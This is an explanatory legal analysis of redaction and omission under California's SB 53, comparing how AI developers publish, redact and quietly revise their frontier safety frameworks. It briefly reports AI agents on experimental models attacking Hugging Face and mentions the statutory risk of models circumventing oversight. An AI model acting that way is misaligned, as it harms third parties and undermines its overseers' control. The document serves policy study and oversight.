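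Companies sometimes consult the government about what to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

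The companies made this announcement voluntarily, not as an SB 53 filing. It does not mention the law, and they needed no statutory ground for leaving details out. They may not have to describe the discovery in a later transparency report, because a model that only helps a human codebreaker could fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight.

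The case is still a good example of publishing a general risk while withholding the specific vulnerability. It also shows that people can act on a warning without knowing the flaw. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. The companies' reason for secrecy also depended on the target. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks that affected no systems in production, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of the AES cipher.

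Accounts differ on how much the government directed the companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA was disputing such accounts. It matters for redaction whether the government asked or ordered. A company that removes a passage because an agency asked it to must still rely on the national-security ground. If a law forbids publication, the company can rely on its duty to comply.

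### When another law requires the redaction

The last ground covers information that a statute, regulation or similar rule forbids the company to publish, such as personal data protected by a privacy law. It does not let the company redact a candid test result just because the result might help a future plaintiff, since no law requires that redaction.

**Classification** can compel a redaction, though it rarely applies to a company's own research. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A test result may be classified if the company ran the test for an agency or used classified material in it, but not just because the result is alarming. Employees with security clearances can go to prison for publishing classified information. The NSA has considered requiring clearances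 for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such a rule could bring more of the companies' research under legal secrecy.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts data about their design no matter who produces it. A model could therefore, in principle, generate restricted information from public physics. Courts have hardly tested how far the restriction reaches. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

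**Export-control law** is less likely to require a redaction. The Commerce Department's rules generally stop applying to unclassified technology once it is publicly available without restriction, including on a website. A company may therefore be free to publish a detail it could not send privately to an engineer abroad. The State Department's rules on military technology are stricter. The department has taken the position that people need approval before making controlled technical data public, but an AI safety framework has little reason to contain such data.

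Governments have occasionally applied export law to scientific papers. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led one of the H5N1 teams, to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. But SB 53 refers only to federal and state law, so a developer bound by a Dutch or British secrecy rule would have to justify its redaction on another ground.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract forbids the developer to acknowledge a test, the developer can argue that it needs neither a redaction nor a notice. Because the conflict must be strict, a developer should not be able to rely on a vague confidentiality clause if it could satisfy both the contract and SB 53 by describing the test in general terms.

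### Passages 2 and 3 of the worked example

Tamarack's lawyer has already dealt with the training method in passage 1. Passage 2 of the draft framework reads:

> We store unreleased weights at our data centres in Reno and Columbus. Six engineers, listed in Appendix B, can copy them, and a second engineer must approve each copy. In April an outside firm tested these controls and took a full set of weights out of Columbus through the backup system, which does not require a second approval. We will close this gap by September.

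The cities and names would help a thief choose a building to enter or a person to bribe. They add almost nothing to a reader's understanding of Tamarack's security practices, so the lawyer can leave them out as detail that SB 53 doesn't require. The lawyer should keep the number of engineers, because it shows how tightly Tamarack controls access and is of little use to a thief without the names.

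The failed test is more difficult. If Tamarack could repair the backup system within a couple of weeks, it could do that first and then publish the whole account, since SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a materially modified framework. In this case the repair will take months. The lawyer redacts the route on cybersecurity grounds but leaves the fact that the test succeeded. She also makes the repair date less exact, so that thieves don't learn how long they have. The published version reads:

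> We store unreleased weights at two data centres. Six engineers can copy them, and a second engineer must approve each copy. In April an outside firm tested these controls and took out a full set of weights [redacted]. We will close this gap by the end of the year.

If the fault lies in backup software that other companies use, Tamarack should also warn the supplier. SB 53 does not require this, but the working group advises it. Once Tamarack has repaired its own system, it could keep redacting the route only on public-safety grounds, and only while other users remained exposed.

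Passage 3 reproduces three questions from the biological-weapons test mentioned in passage 1, along with the model's correct answers. Two of the answers explain how to fix a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus. The third covers a routine safety procedure found in textbooks.

The two dangerous questions qualify for redaction on public-safety grounds. Removing only the answers would not be enough, because the questions themselves reveal which steps tend to fail. Tamarack may also worry that future models will train on published questions, which would spoil the test. That is a sensible reason to keep a test private, but on its own it is a weak public-safety argument, and it would apply equally to the harmless question. The lawyer keeps that one as a sample and replaces the others with a general description:

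> The test has 120 questions, written by virologists outside the company. Most ask the model to work out why a laboratory procedure with a dangerous virus failed. The model answers 67% correctly, compared with an average of 55% for practising virologists. [Two sample questions redacted.]

Readers can now see that the model outperforms specialists at a dangerous task, which they could not have learned from the questions alone. Tamarack could also have left the samples out of the draft.

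## Explaining a redaction and keeping the full text

The bracketed marks in Tamarack's published framework show readers where text is missing, but SB 53 also requires a developer to give the "character and justification" of each redaction wherever it publishes the document. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years (section 22757.12(f)(2)).

A developer that leaves out a detail because SB 53 doesn't require it doesn't have to explain the omission to readers or keep a copy of the detail. This gives companies a reason to omit rather than redact whenever they can argue that the law allows it, and stricter standards for redaction notices would strengthen that reason.

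### What a notice has to contain

The character of a redaction is most naturally read as the kind of information removed, such as a training method or a test question. The justification is the reason a permitted ground applies. A reader who sees only "trade secret" in a notice knows the ground but not what was removed or why a rival would want it.

The description of a redaction must appear in the published document, so a letter to Cal OES would not be enough. If a developer posts its framework as a PDF and as a web page, each version needs the description, as does any later edition that repeats the redaction.

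The developer must describe what it redacted "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the description can be vaguer where a full one would reveal the secret. For example, if a company redacts the fact that it works with an intelligence agency, describing the missing text as "our work with an intelligence agency" would disclose that fact. In rare cases, even marking that text was removed might reveal too much, and the developer could then argue that it need not give any notice. The phrase limits only the duty to describe, so a developer that can explain nothing must still keep the unredacted text.

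SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a notice must be, or whether one notice can cover many redactions. It also doesn't expressly authorise any agency to settle these questions by regulation, since the only regulations it expressly authorises concern federal incident-reporting rules that could stand in for California's. The Attorney General could still publish guidance. A related question is how detailed the frameworks themselves should be, which the Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treats as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

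### The Vaughn index

US courts have dealt with unexplained redactions for half a century under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal counterpart of the CPRA. FOIA applies to federal agencies, not AI companies, but redactions under SB 53 raise much the same problem because only the party that wants secrecy has read the redacted text.

Robert Vaughn, a law professor studying the Civil Service Commission, asked for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The government claimed three exemptions for documents that probably ran to many hundreds of pages. Its only evidence about their contents was an affidavit giving an official's opinion that they were exempt. The D.C. Circuit's *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) points out that Vaughn could not contest a description of documents he had never seen, and that a judge could check it only by reading them all.

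A federal appeals court in Washington held that judges would no longer accept "conclusory and generalized allegations of exemptions". The government had to divide the documents into manageable parts and match each part to a justification. Lawyers now call the resulting list a Vaughn index. The court also explained that agencies claim exemptions too broadly because they gain little by disclosing, lose little by refusing, and make a court's review harder by withholding more material.

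A long index can still be useless. When the Church of Scientology sued for its FBI files, the FBI produced a series of affidavits between January 1976 and October 1977. The government argued that a reader could work out the reason for every deletion by reading five of them together. But different affidavits claimed different exemptions for the same documents. One document had six deletions based on three exemptions, and nothing showed which exemption applied to which deletion.

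The D.C. Circuit's *Founding Church of Scientology v. Bell* (1979) sets out three requirements for an index:

1. it must be a single document, complete in itself;
2. it must adequately describe each withheld document or deletion;
3. it must state the exemption claimed for each one and explain why that exemption is relevant.

The explanation need not reveal the secret, but it must be specific enough to "permit a reasoned judgment as to whether the material is actually exempt". The court also rejected the trial judge's view that the FBI's generous release of other memos meant it didn't have to justify its withholding further. By the same logic, a developer that publishes a 200-page system card should still have to explain each redaction in it.

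The second and third requirements suggest that one notice may cover many redactions if readers can tell which reason applies to each. According to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, some agencies do this with a coded index. They divide exemptions into categories, explain each category once and mark the relevant code on the documents. A developer that removes the same supplier's name in forty places could explain the redaction once and mark each place with the same code. But a single statement that "we have made redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety" would repeat the FBI's mistake, because readers could not match the reasons to the redactions.

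A developer doesn't need to copy the whole Vaughn index procedure. An agency prepares a Vaughn index after someone has sued, mainly to help a judge decide the case, whereas an SB 53 notice is for anyone who reads the document, and a judge might never see the redacted text. The notice is closer to the letter an agency sends when it first refuses a request.

### Why reasons turn into boilerplate

FOIA requires that letter to give the agency's "reasons". In *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions* (2026), Steven Foster, an Army captain and government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that many agencies nevertheless send stock phrases and an exemption number. He blames weak enforcement. A proper explanation takes time, and an agency that sends a stock phrase instead faces no consequences unless somebody sues. Federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests in the 2024 fiscal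 year, but requesters filed only 889 lawsuits in the 2024 calendar year, fewer than one for every thousand requests.

Agencies are rarely penalized for a poor explanation, even when they are sued. The judge decides afresh whether the agency may withhold the material, and usually orders a proper index at that point. Officials learn that they don't have to provide a Vaughn index before litigation, and some wrongly conclude that any explanation will do. A vague reason also makes it easier for the agency to switch to a different one later.

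Foster relies mainly on court decisions, the figures above and the incentives they create, and does not measure how often agencies use boilerplate. Foster asked three agencies for their policies on explaining redactions. One declined to process the request, another sent two documents that didn't address the question, and the third found no relevant records.

Under Foster's standard, an agency should give reasons "sufficient to allow a reasonable requester to evaluate the underlying claim". Suppose someone asks for the records that a contractor submitted on a government project. Replying only that they contain confidential commercial information isn't enough. A better reply would explain that three documents list the contractor's vendors and subcontractors, that the lists show how the contractor carried out the project, that the contractor has never published them, and that the agency promised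 to keep them confidential. An official who has thought about the reasons can quickly write them down in a few sentences. A wholly redacted document needs more explanation than a few missing names on an otherwise readable page.

The main textual objection is that Congress required only "reasons" in FOIA, but "specific reasons" in at least seven other provisions. Foster replies that a reason that is less than specific may still have to be sufficient. A developer could make the same objection under SB 53, since the California Legislature did not write "specific justification".

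SB 53's own text is a better guide than FOIA to how detailed the description of a redaction must be. It lets developers say less where a fuller description would harm the interest that the redaction protects. Developers would almost never need that allowance if a bare label such as "trade secret" were always enough, because the label reveals so little. The Legislature evidently expected descriptions detailed enough to create some risk.

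AI companies have much the same incentives as the agencies Foster discusses, but their oversight is weaker in one respect, because only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, whereas a FOIA requester can go to court. But a company that publishes a few documents a year can't use a backlog of requests as an excuse. A reasonable adaptation of Foster's standard would require enough explanation for readers to judge whether the claimed ground fits and whether the missing text is likely to change their view of the risk. They could then complain to the Attorney General or question the company through the contact channel that every transparency report must provide, although SB 53 doesn't require the company to answer.

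### When a redaction misleads

A developer that complies with the redaction clause can still violate section 22757.12(e), which forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its own framework. The ban is not limited to the published documents, so it can apply to a blog post or an interview.

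The text that remains after a redaction and the notice are both statements, although the deletion itself is not. SB 53 does not define "materially" or "misleading". A sensible test is to compare what careful readers would conclude from the published version and from the full text. If readers of the published version would think the model significantly safer, or the company significantly more careful, the redaction is probably misleading.

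Suppose a draft report states that a model refused 98% of requests for help with weapons in English but only 61% in other languages. If the company redacts everything after "English", readers will think the safeguard nearly always works. Marking the redaction helps a little, but many readers would assume it hides a technical detail. The company might have a public-safety reason to conceal which languages work best for an attacker. It could leave those languages unnamed and still disclose that the safeguard was much weaker outside English.

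Removing a comparison can be just as misleading. If Tamarack had published its model's 67% score on the virology questions without the virologists' average of 55%, the score would have looked mediocre.

Less exact wording isn't necessarily misleading. In its draft, Tamarack promised to repair its backup system by September, and in the published version, by the end of the year. The published version is still true, and if anything, readers will overestimate how long the weakness will last. Replacing the date with "very soon" would be harder to defend, because it could lead readers to underestimate that time.

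The explanation of a redaction can mislead even if the rest of the document doesn't. If a company describes a failed safety test as "technical details of our evaluation", or claims a trade secret when it only wants to avoid embarrassment, it may be making a misleading statement about how it manages risk.

The ban has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim isn't protected. A company that published the 98% figure and later found a fault in the test could rely on the exception if it had good reason to trust the result at the time, but it could not keep repeating the figure after finding the fault. A company that deliberately removed the worse half of a result would also struggle to use the exception, because it knew what the full sentence said.

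The exception does not cover the redaction clause. A developer that honestly but wrongly believes a redaction is necessary has still breached the clause, although the size of any penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The ban may also encourage vague notices, because "for security reasons" is harder to disprove than a precise explanation. The good-faith exception reduces this problem, since a company that checks its reasons before publishing them faces little risk from an honest mistake.

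### Notices for the worked example

Tamarack's lawyer now has to explain the redactions in its three passages. These explanations are models, not notices that companies have written.

| Passage | Weak notice | Sound notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training method | "Redacted to protect confidential business information." | "We removed 25 words describing a change to our training method. The method is a trade secret: competitors could copy it, and only staff bound by confidentiality agreements know it. The next sentence gives its effect on our biological-weapons test." |
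| 2. Removal of the weights | "Redacted for security reasons." | "We removed the route by which the testers took the weights. We have not yet repaired this weakness, and describing it would endanger our cybersecurity by helping an attacker repeat the theft. We will review this redaction when the repair is complete." |
| 3. Virology questions | "Two sample questions redacted." | "We removed two of three sample questions, with the model's correct answers. They explain how to fix failed attempts to grow a dangerous virus, and we found no public source for the same instructions. Publishing them would endanger public safety. The third question appears in full." |

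In passage 1, the weak notice cites "confidential business information", which isn't a ground for redaction under SB 53. The term is broader than "trade secrets" and could include a damaging test result. The sound notice covers both parts of the trade-secret definition without mentioning the second model or the ratio. SB 53 doesn't require a word count, but FOIA generally requires agencies to estimate how much they have withheld. Here, the count shows readers that only part of a sentence is missing.

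The notice for passage 2 would be more informative if it said "We removed the reason why the second approval did not apply," but that would also direct a thief to the weakness. The lawyer promises only to review the redaction. She doesn't promise to publish the route, because other users of the same backup software may still be exposed. She words the promise carefully because the notice will be part of the developer's framework, and a large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework.

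For passage 3, the weak notice is the mark Tamarack originally used, which gives the character of the redaction but no justification. The sound version includes a factual claim about public sources, so before publishing it, the lawyer asks the evaluation team to search those sources for the same instructions.

### Keeping the full text

SB 53 requires a developer to retain "the unredacted information" for five years but doesn't specify when the period begins. Suppose Tamarack first publishes passage 1 in June 2027 and repeats it with the same redaction every year until June 2030. It could delete the redacted words in June 2032 if the period runs from the first publication, but would have to keep them until June 2035 if it runs from the last. The later date is safer and fits the text better, because the redaction clause applies to each publication separately.

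SB 53 is also unclear about whether the developer must keep the whole document or only the words it removed. A file containing just the 25 words from passage 1 might satisfy the statute, but a reviewer could not tell what the developer had removed them from. The law does not require the developer to keep the evidence for a redaction, such as the records showing that nobody had disclosed the training method.

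The law sets no rules for how companies store the text they redact. This is risky because an archive of that text gathers a company's most sensitive passages in one place. A thief who found Tamarack's archive would get the training recipe, the route to the weights and the virology answers together.

The developer doesn't have to file the copy with Cal OES or anyone else. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more broadly that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Compulsory filing would let officials compare the redacted and full versions without first suspecting something. It would also put the secrets in a second place, and SB 53's public-records exemption doesn't mention such copies.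 As things stand, an official who wants the text has to ask for it or try to compel its production, perhaps with an investigative subpoena like the one Attorney General Bonta served on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The penalty clause does not mention retention either. It covers a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. If Tamarack published a compliant document and destroyed the unredacted original a year later, the Attorney General would have to argue that the published document was no longer "compliant", which is a strained reading. Tamarack could make the retention duty easier to enforce by writing it into its framework.

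A careful developer would do somewhat more than SB 53 expressly requires:

- Keep the complete text of every redacted version, with the removed words marked.
- Record each publication date, and restart the five years whenever a new version repeats the redaction.
- Attach a note, written at the time, explaining who approved each redaction, on what ground, and why a smaller one would not have been enough.
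- Keep the test results and other evidence behind the redaction for the same period.
- Encrypt the archive, limit and log access to it, and exempt it from automatic deletion.
- Check every year that someone can still open the files.
- Suspend deletion if an investigation or lawsuit may involve the text, even after five years.

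## What developers have published, redacted and left out

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts information needs a legal ground, must give notice of the redaction and must keep an unredacted copy, but these requirements don't apply to information it leaves out. The law requires so little detail that a company can keep most of what it knows private by omitting it, and the current frameworks of OpenAI and xAI contain no marked redactions.

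### Telling omission from redaction

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. A company can describe its approach to securing model weights without naming a building or an alarm setting. The transparency report needs only "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results, which can be a paragraph long. The statute encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports, so the Legislature must have expected some of them to publish only the minimum.

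A practical test is whether the document would still satisfy SB 53 with the passage removed and no mark in its place. If so, leaving the passage out is an omission. Otherwise, the developer may withhold it only by redacting it on a permitted ground and with a notice.

Under this test, Tamarack's lawyer could remove the city names from passage 2 but not the whole passage, because the security of unreleased weights is one of the ten subjects.

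The test is harder to apply when a framework covers a subject in almost no detail. On the Assembly committee's reading, which sets no particular standard for the explanation, a developer could satisfy the duty to address third-party assessment by writing "We do not use outside assessors", but not by omitting the subject. It also matters whether the developer could ever break the commitment it makes. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and that duty achieves little if the developer commits only to "appropriate measures". A court might still accept such wording, because the statute sets no minimum level of detail.

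The ban on misleading statements limits omissions as well as redactions. In the earlier example, a report giving only the 98% refusal rate for English would mislead readers whether the company redacted the lower rate for other languages or left it out.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the duty to publish one took effect. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which document had served as its SB 53 framework since January, although its voluntary Preparedness Framework was already public.

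xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, declared that it complied with SB 53. Its replacement, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and does not mention the law.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 May 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Marked redactions | None, so no ground or justification | None, so no ground or justification |
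| Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, logging, monitoring, physical inspections, outside testing | Encryption, access by role, real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers, a "Security Goal" that the company reviews yearly |
| Internal use | One clause, covering internal models "in some cases" | No section; a general statement that risk management runs through training and deployment |
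| Danger thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Mentions tiers and thresholds but defines none |
| Outside assessors | The company "may" seek their input | Mentions expert interviews and red-teaming, but no outside assessor of catastrophic risk |

OpenAI describes its weight security more specifically than xAI does, disclosing, for example, that the systems running its models restrict outgoing traffic by default. Neither company says how capable an attacker its defences could stop. xAI lists the attackers that its Security Goal must consider, including state-sponsored ones, but its framework does not include the goal itself. These gaps all look like omissions rather than redactions, since each company has described an approach and SB 53 does not ask for a security rating.

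OpenAI's treatment of internal use is more doubtful. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. In its framework, OpenAI says its processes apply to internal models "in some cases" with respect to that last risk. It doesn't say which cases, and this statement covers only the risk that the statute gives as an example. OpenAI could reply that a later passage does describe an approach, because it lets a model proceed to internal use only if its remaining risk is acceptable. Internal use proved important two months later, when agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face.

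xAI has a harder case to make on thresholds. Its framework promises that, when deciding whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, contains the same sentence and then sets out the tiers. xAI's has no tiers. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing" its thresholds, and xAI describes only the assessing, in general terms. This is closer to a failure to comply than to an omission, though xAI could argue that weighing the probability of a harm against its severity is its approach.

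*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) records that xAI's December framework set a maximum dishonesty rate of one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The June version is less precise and drops this threshold. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of AI companies' frameworks line by line and counted 44 material changes between xAI's two versions, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu found no published account of the changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a "material modification" within 30 days but doesn't define the term. Zhu also counted changes to single commitments, while the statute applies to the framework as a whole. But if dropping the MASK threshold was a material modification, xAI had to publish a justification by the end of July.

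### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI's and xAI's documents contain no redactions, but other developers may have redacted theirs. The other developers' documents show more ways to omit detail without marking a redaction.

**Anthropic** has two frameworks. In December 2025, it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is its compliance document for SB 53 and covers model weight security, incident response, and the tiers it uses to judge how dangerous a model is. Anthropic said in the announcement that its other framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, remains voluntary and may go further than the law.

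The current version dates from 24 July 2026 and has a changelog covering all four versions so far. According to Zhu, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the company's account of what it changed. In the June entry, for instance, Anthropic says that it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but not whether a model now reaches the threshold sooner or later. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to keep old versions online, and its retention duty covers only redacted information.

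In its announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon such commitments "quietly". The law makes this harder, because companies must publish a justification for any material modification to their frameworks. But a company can explain why it changed its framework without listing every commitment it dropped.

**Google** has published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. It sets a new security standard for misuse risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this standard as the second of RAND's five security levels plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Naming a level can tell the public more than listing security measures, because anyone can look up what the level is meant to withstand, and it doesn't reveal how to break in.

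The same commentary calls Google's new governance section thin. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the company's leadership. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance, one of its ten subjects, but doesn't expressly require it to identify who holds a veto. Google had already made its account less specific in September 2025, when it moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 and replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function". Zhu cites this change as one example of a weakened commitment.

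In the changelog of its second framework, dated 7 April 2026, **Meta** plainly discloses an important retreat. Its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta was less open in March 2025, before SB 53 became law, when it replaced the file of its first framework without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones available.

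**Microsoft** revised its framework in February 2026 and now promises to discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six. In the changelog, which Zhu quotes, Microsoft describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and that minimum may have given Microsoft a reason to do less than it had promised voluntarily.

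### Redactions in voluntary reports

The clearest examples of redaction come from documents that SB 53 doesn't require. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary, and the policy has a section on "Publication and Redactions" for the company's Risk Reports. The reports discuss the dangers of Anthropic's models and whether the company should continue developing and deploying them. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). The page lists the reports separately from the compliance framework.

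Anthropic (2025) said it removed passages from a pilot version of such a report either because they would have directly increased the risk of misuse or because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". An internal review team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the full text.

The first reason resembles SB 53's public-safety ground. The second is broader than the trade-secret ground, because "commercially sensitive" information could include an embarrassing test result. But it is also narrower in one respect, because Anthropic's standard requires weighing the company's interest against the public's, and SB 53 does not. Under that standard, before redacting its method, the developer of the cheap new safety test in Hattingh's example would have to consider whether outsiders had a good enough reason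 to see it.

The pilot report's explanation of its redactions would make a poor notice under SB 53, because it attributes every redaction to "either" one reason "or" the other. Readers can't tell which reason applies to which redaction. The D.C. Circuit found the same fault in the FBI's affidavits.

The February 2026 Risk Report has a more conspicuous gap. Its table of contents lists item 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", so even the appendix's title is missing (Anthropic). The next appendix, on weight security, starts on the same page, so the published version has only a placeholder and its page numbers don't indicate the original's length. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions that an Anthropic report METR had reviewed earlier contained five passages missing from the public version, but that count doesn't show how long they were.

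Anthropic has since changed its policy to require that it disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a news item on Webull, an investment platform. SB 53 imposes a similar duty only on documents developers publish to comply with the law.

A system card can be partly required and partly voluntary, because a developer may put its transparency report inside a longer publication. Suppose a company blacks out a paragraph in a voluntary chapter on the model's effects on jobs. The redaction clause applies to "documents" published to comply with the law, which include the card, so the company may have to notify readers of the redaction. The company could argue that it didn't need to rely on the clause to withhold material the law doesn't require. It can avoid the dispute by explaining the redaction anyway or by publishing the required summaries separately.

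Voluntary reports can also contain bad news. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had left its biological-weapons filters off for eleven months in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the 186-page document for revealing alarming things that the company did not have to disclose. But his favourable view held only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the report itself.

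### Studies of completeness and change

Researchers have scored these documents in several ways, but mostly not for compliance with SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that, by December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks had done so. Some of the twelve, such as the start-up Magic, may fall below SB 53's thresholds for computing power or revenue.

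Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They suggest that regulators could use such assessments to find gaps in what the law requires. But a low score on a risk-management criterion isn't evidence of a violation, because SB 53 lets a developer describe a poor practice and still comply. They also observe that without changelogs, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

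Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, studied documentation for individual models, which is closer to SB 53's transparency report. They found 947 different section names across the documentation for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, including 97 for usage information alone. They then built a scoring system with 23 subsections, based on the EU's AI Act and a Stanford transparency index, and gave safety evaluation a quarter of the weight. They used an automated pipeline to score 50 models for less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

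These "compliance" figures measure adherence to the authors' own scheme, and they predate SB 53's duties. The results also depend heavily on which document is assessed. xAI's model documentation scored well in December 2025, but six months later its framework mentioned risk tiers without defining any.

The more recent *AI Safety Index* credits Google for extending its framework to internal deployment and Meta for saying more in its framework about how it identifies risks. It also recommends that Google make its thresholds measurable. A framework can therefore cover more subjects without letting readers check more of the company's decisions.

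Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions to see what happens to details after publication. A commitment was a statement that the company will, or may, follow some practice. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, its threshold, or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, was enough for a reader to learn that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction.

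The eight pairs that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. Companies did not identify 252 of them (64%) in their accounts. For about half of those, the company named only the general class of commitment that had changed. For the other 118, it did not name even the class. Across all twelve pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of these changes unidentified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

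One of Zhu's examples shows how a revision can remove information without a redaction. Version 2.0 of Google's framework defined a danger threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 said only "from historical rates", and Google's announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". If Google had blacked out the "2x" in a document covered by SB 53, it would have had to explain the redaction and retain the unredacted figure. Rewriting the sentence would require Google, at most, to justify the revised framework as a whole.

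The percentages are less certain than they look. Zhu was the only human coder. A language model helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and models checked it. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Using the two outside models' judgments on a sample changed the main rates by a few points but not the direction of the results, so the general pattern is probably sound.

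Zhu also split the results at 1 January 2026, when SB 53's first duties began. The share of unidentified changes was 60% before and 67% after. Zhu acknowledges that this is weak evidence about the law, because only three pairs come before that date and five after it. Two of the later pairs are also poor tests of SB 53, since one is from Anthropic's voluntary policy and the other is from Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. Without them, the later share is 66% (85 of 129). The results don't suggest that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow, but they are too limited to rule it out.

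### Why marked redactions are scarce

The most likely reason that OpenAI and xAI have marked no redactions is that their frameworks contain little worth redacting. A general phrase such as "encryption of model weights" can be published as it is. A company that describes its defences and tests in detail will sometimes include information it can't publish. Anthropic's voluntary reports support this explanation, since they are far more detailed and do contain redactions.

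OpenAI's framework suggests a related reason why a developer might have nothing to redact. The document also serves as the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the EU's code of practice for AI models. Companies that sign the code supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so they can write a confidential version for the regulator and a general one for the public. The general version leaves out the sensitive details from the start, and California readers get a summary written partly for the EU.

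Companies also have a reason to avoid visible redactions, which show the Attorney General, journalists and rivals that a sensitive passage exists. A company may have to defend both the redaction and the accompanying notice. It seems plausible that lawyers would rather make a sentence vaguer than redact it, but none of the published documents records such a decision.

A company could also have removed required text without saying so. That would usually violate SB 53, except in the rare case where any notice would reveal the secret. Readers can't rule it out from the published frameworks, because an unmarked deletion looks the same as text the company never wrote.

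The number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy. OpenAI's 20-page framework and xAI's shorter one have none, so by that measure they are more open than a Risk Report of more than 100 pages with one appendix removed. The count also treats a deleted word and a deleted appendix as equal. Tamarack's three passages contained three redactions in total. Its lawyer could have avoided them all by writing only that the company had changed its training method, tested its security and measured its model's knowledge of virology. Readers would then not have learned the test scores or that testers had taken a set of weights.

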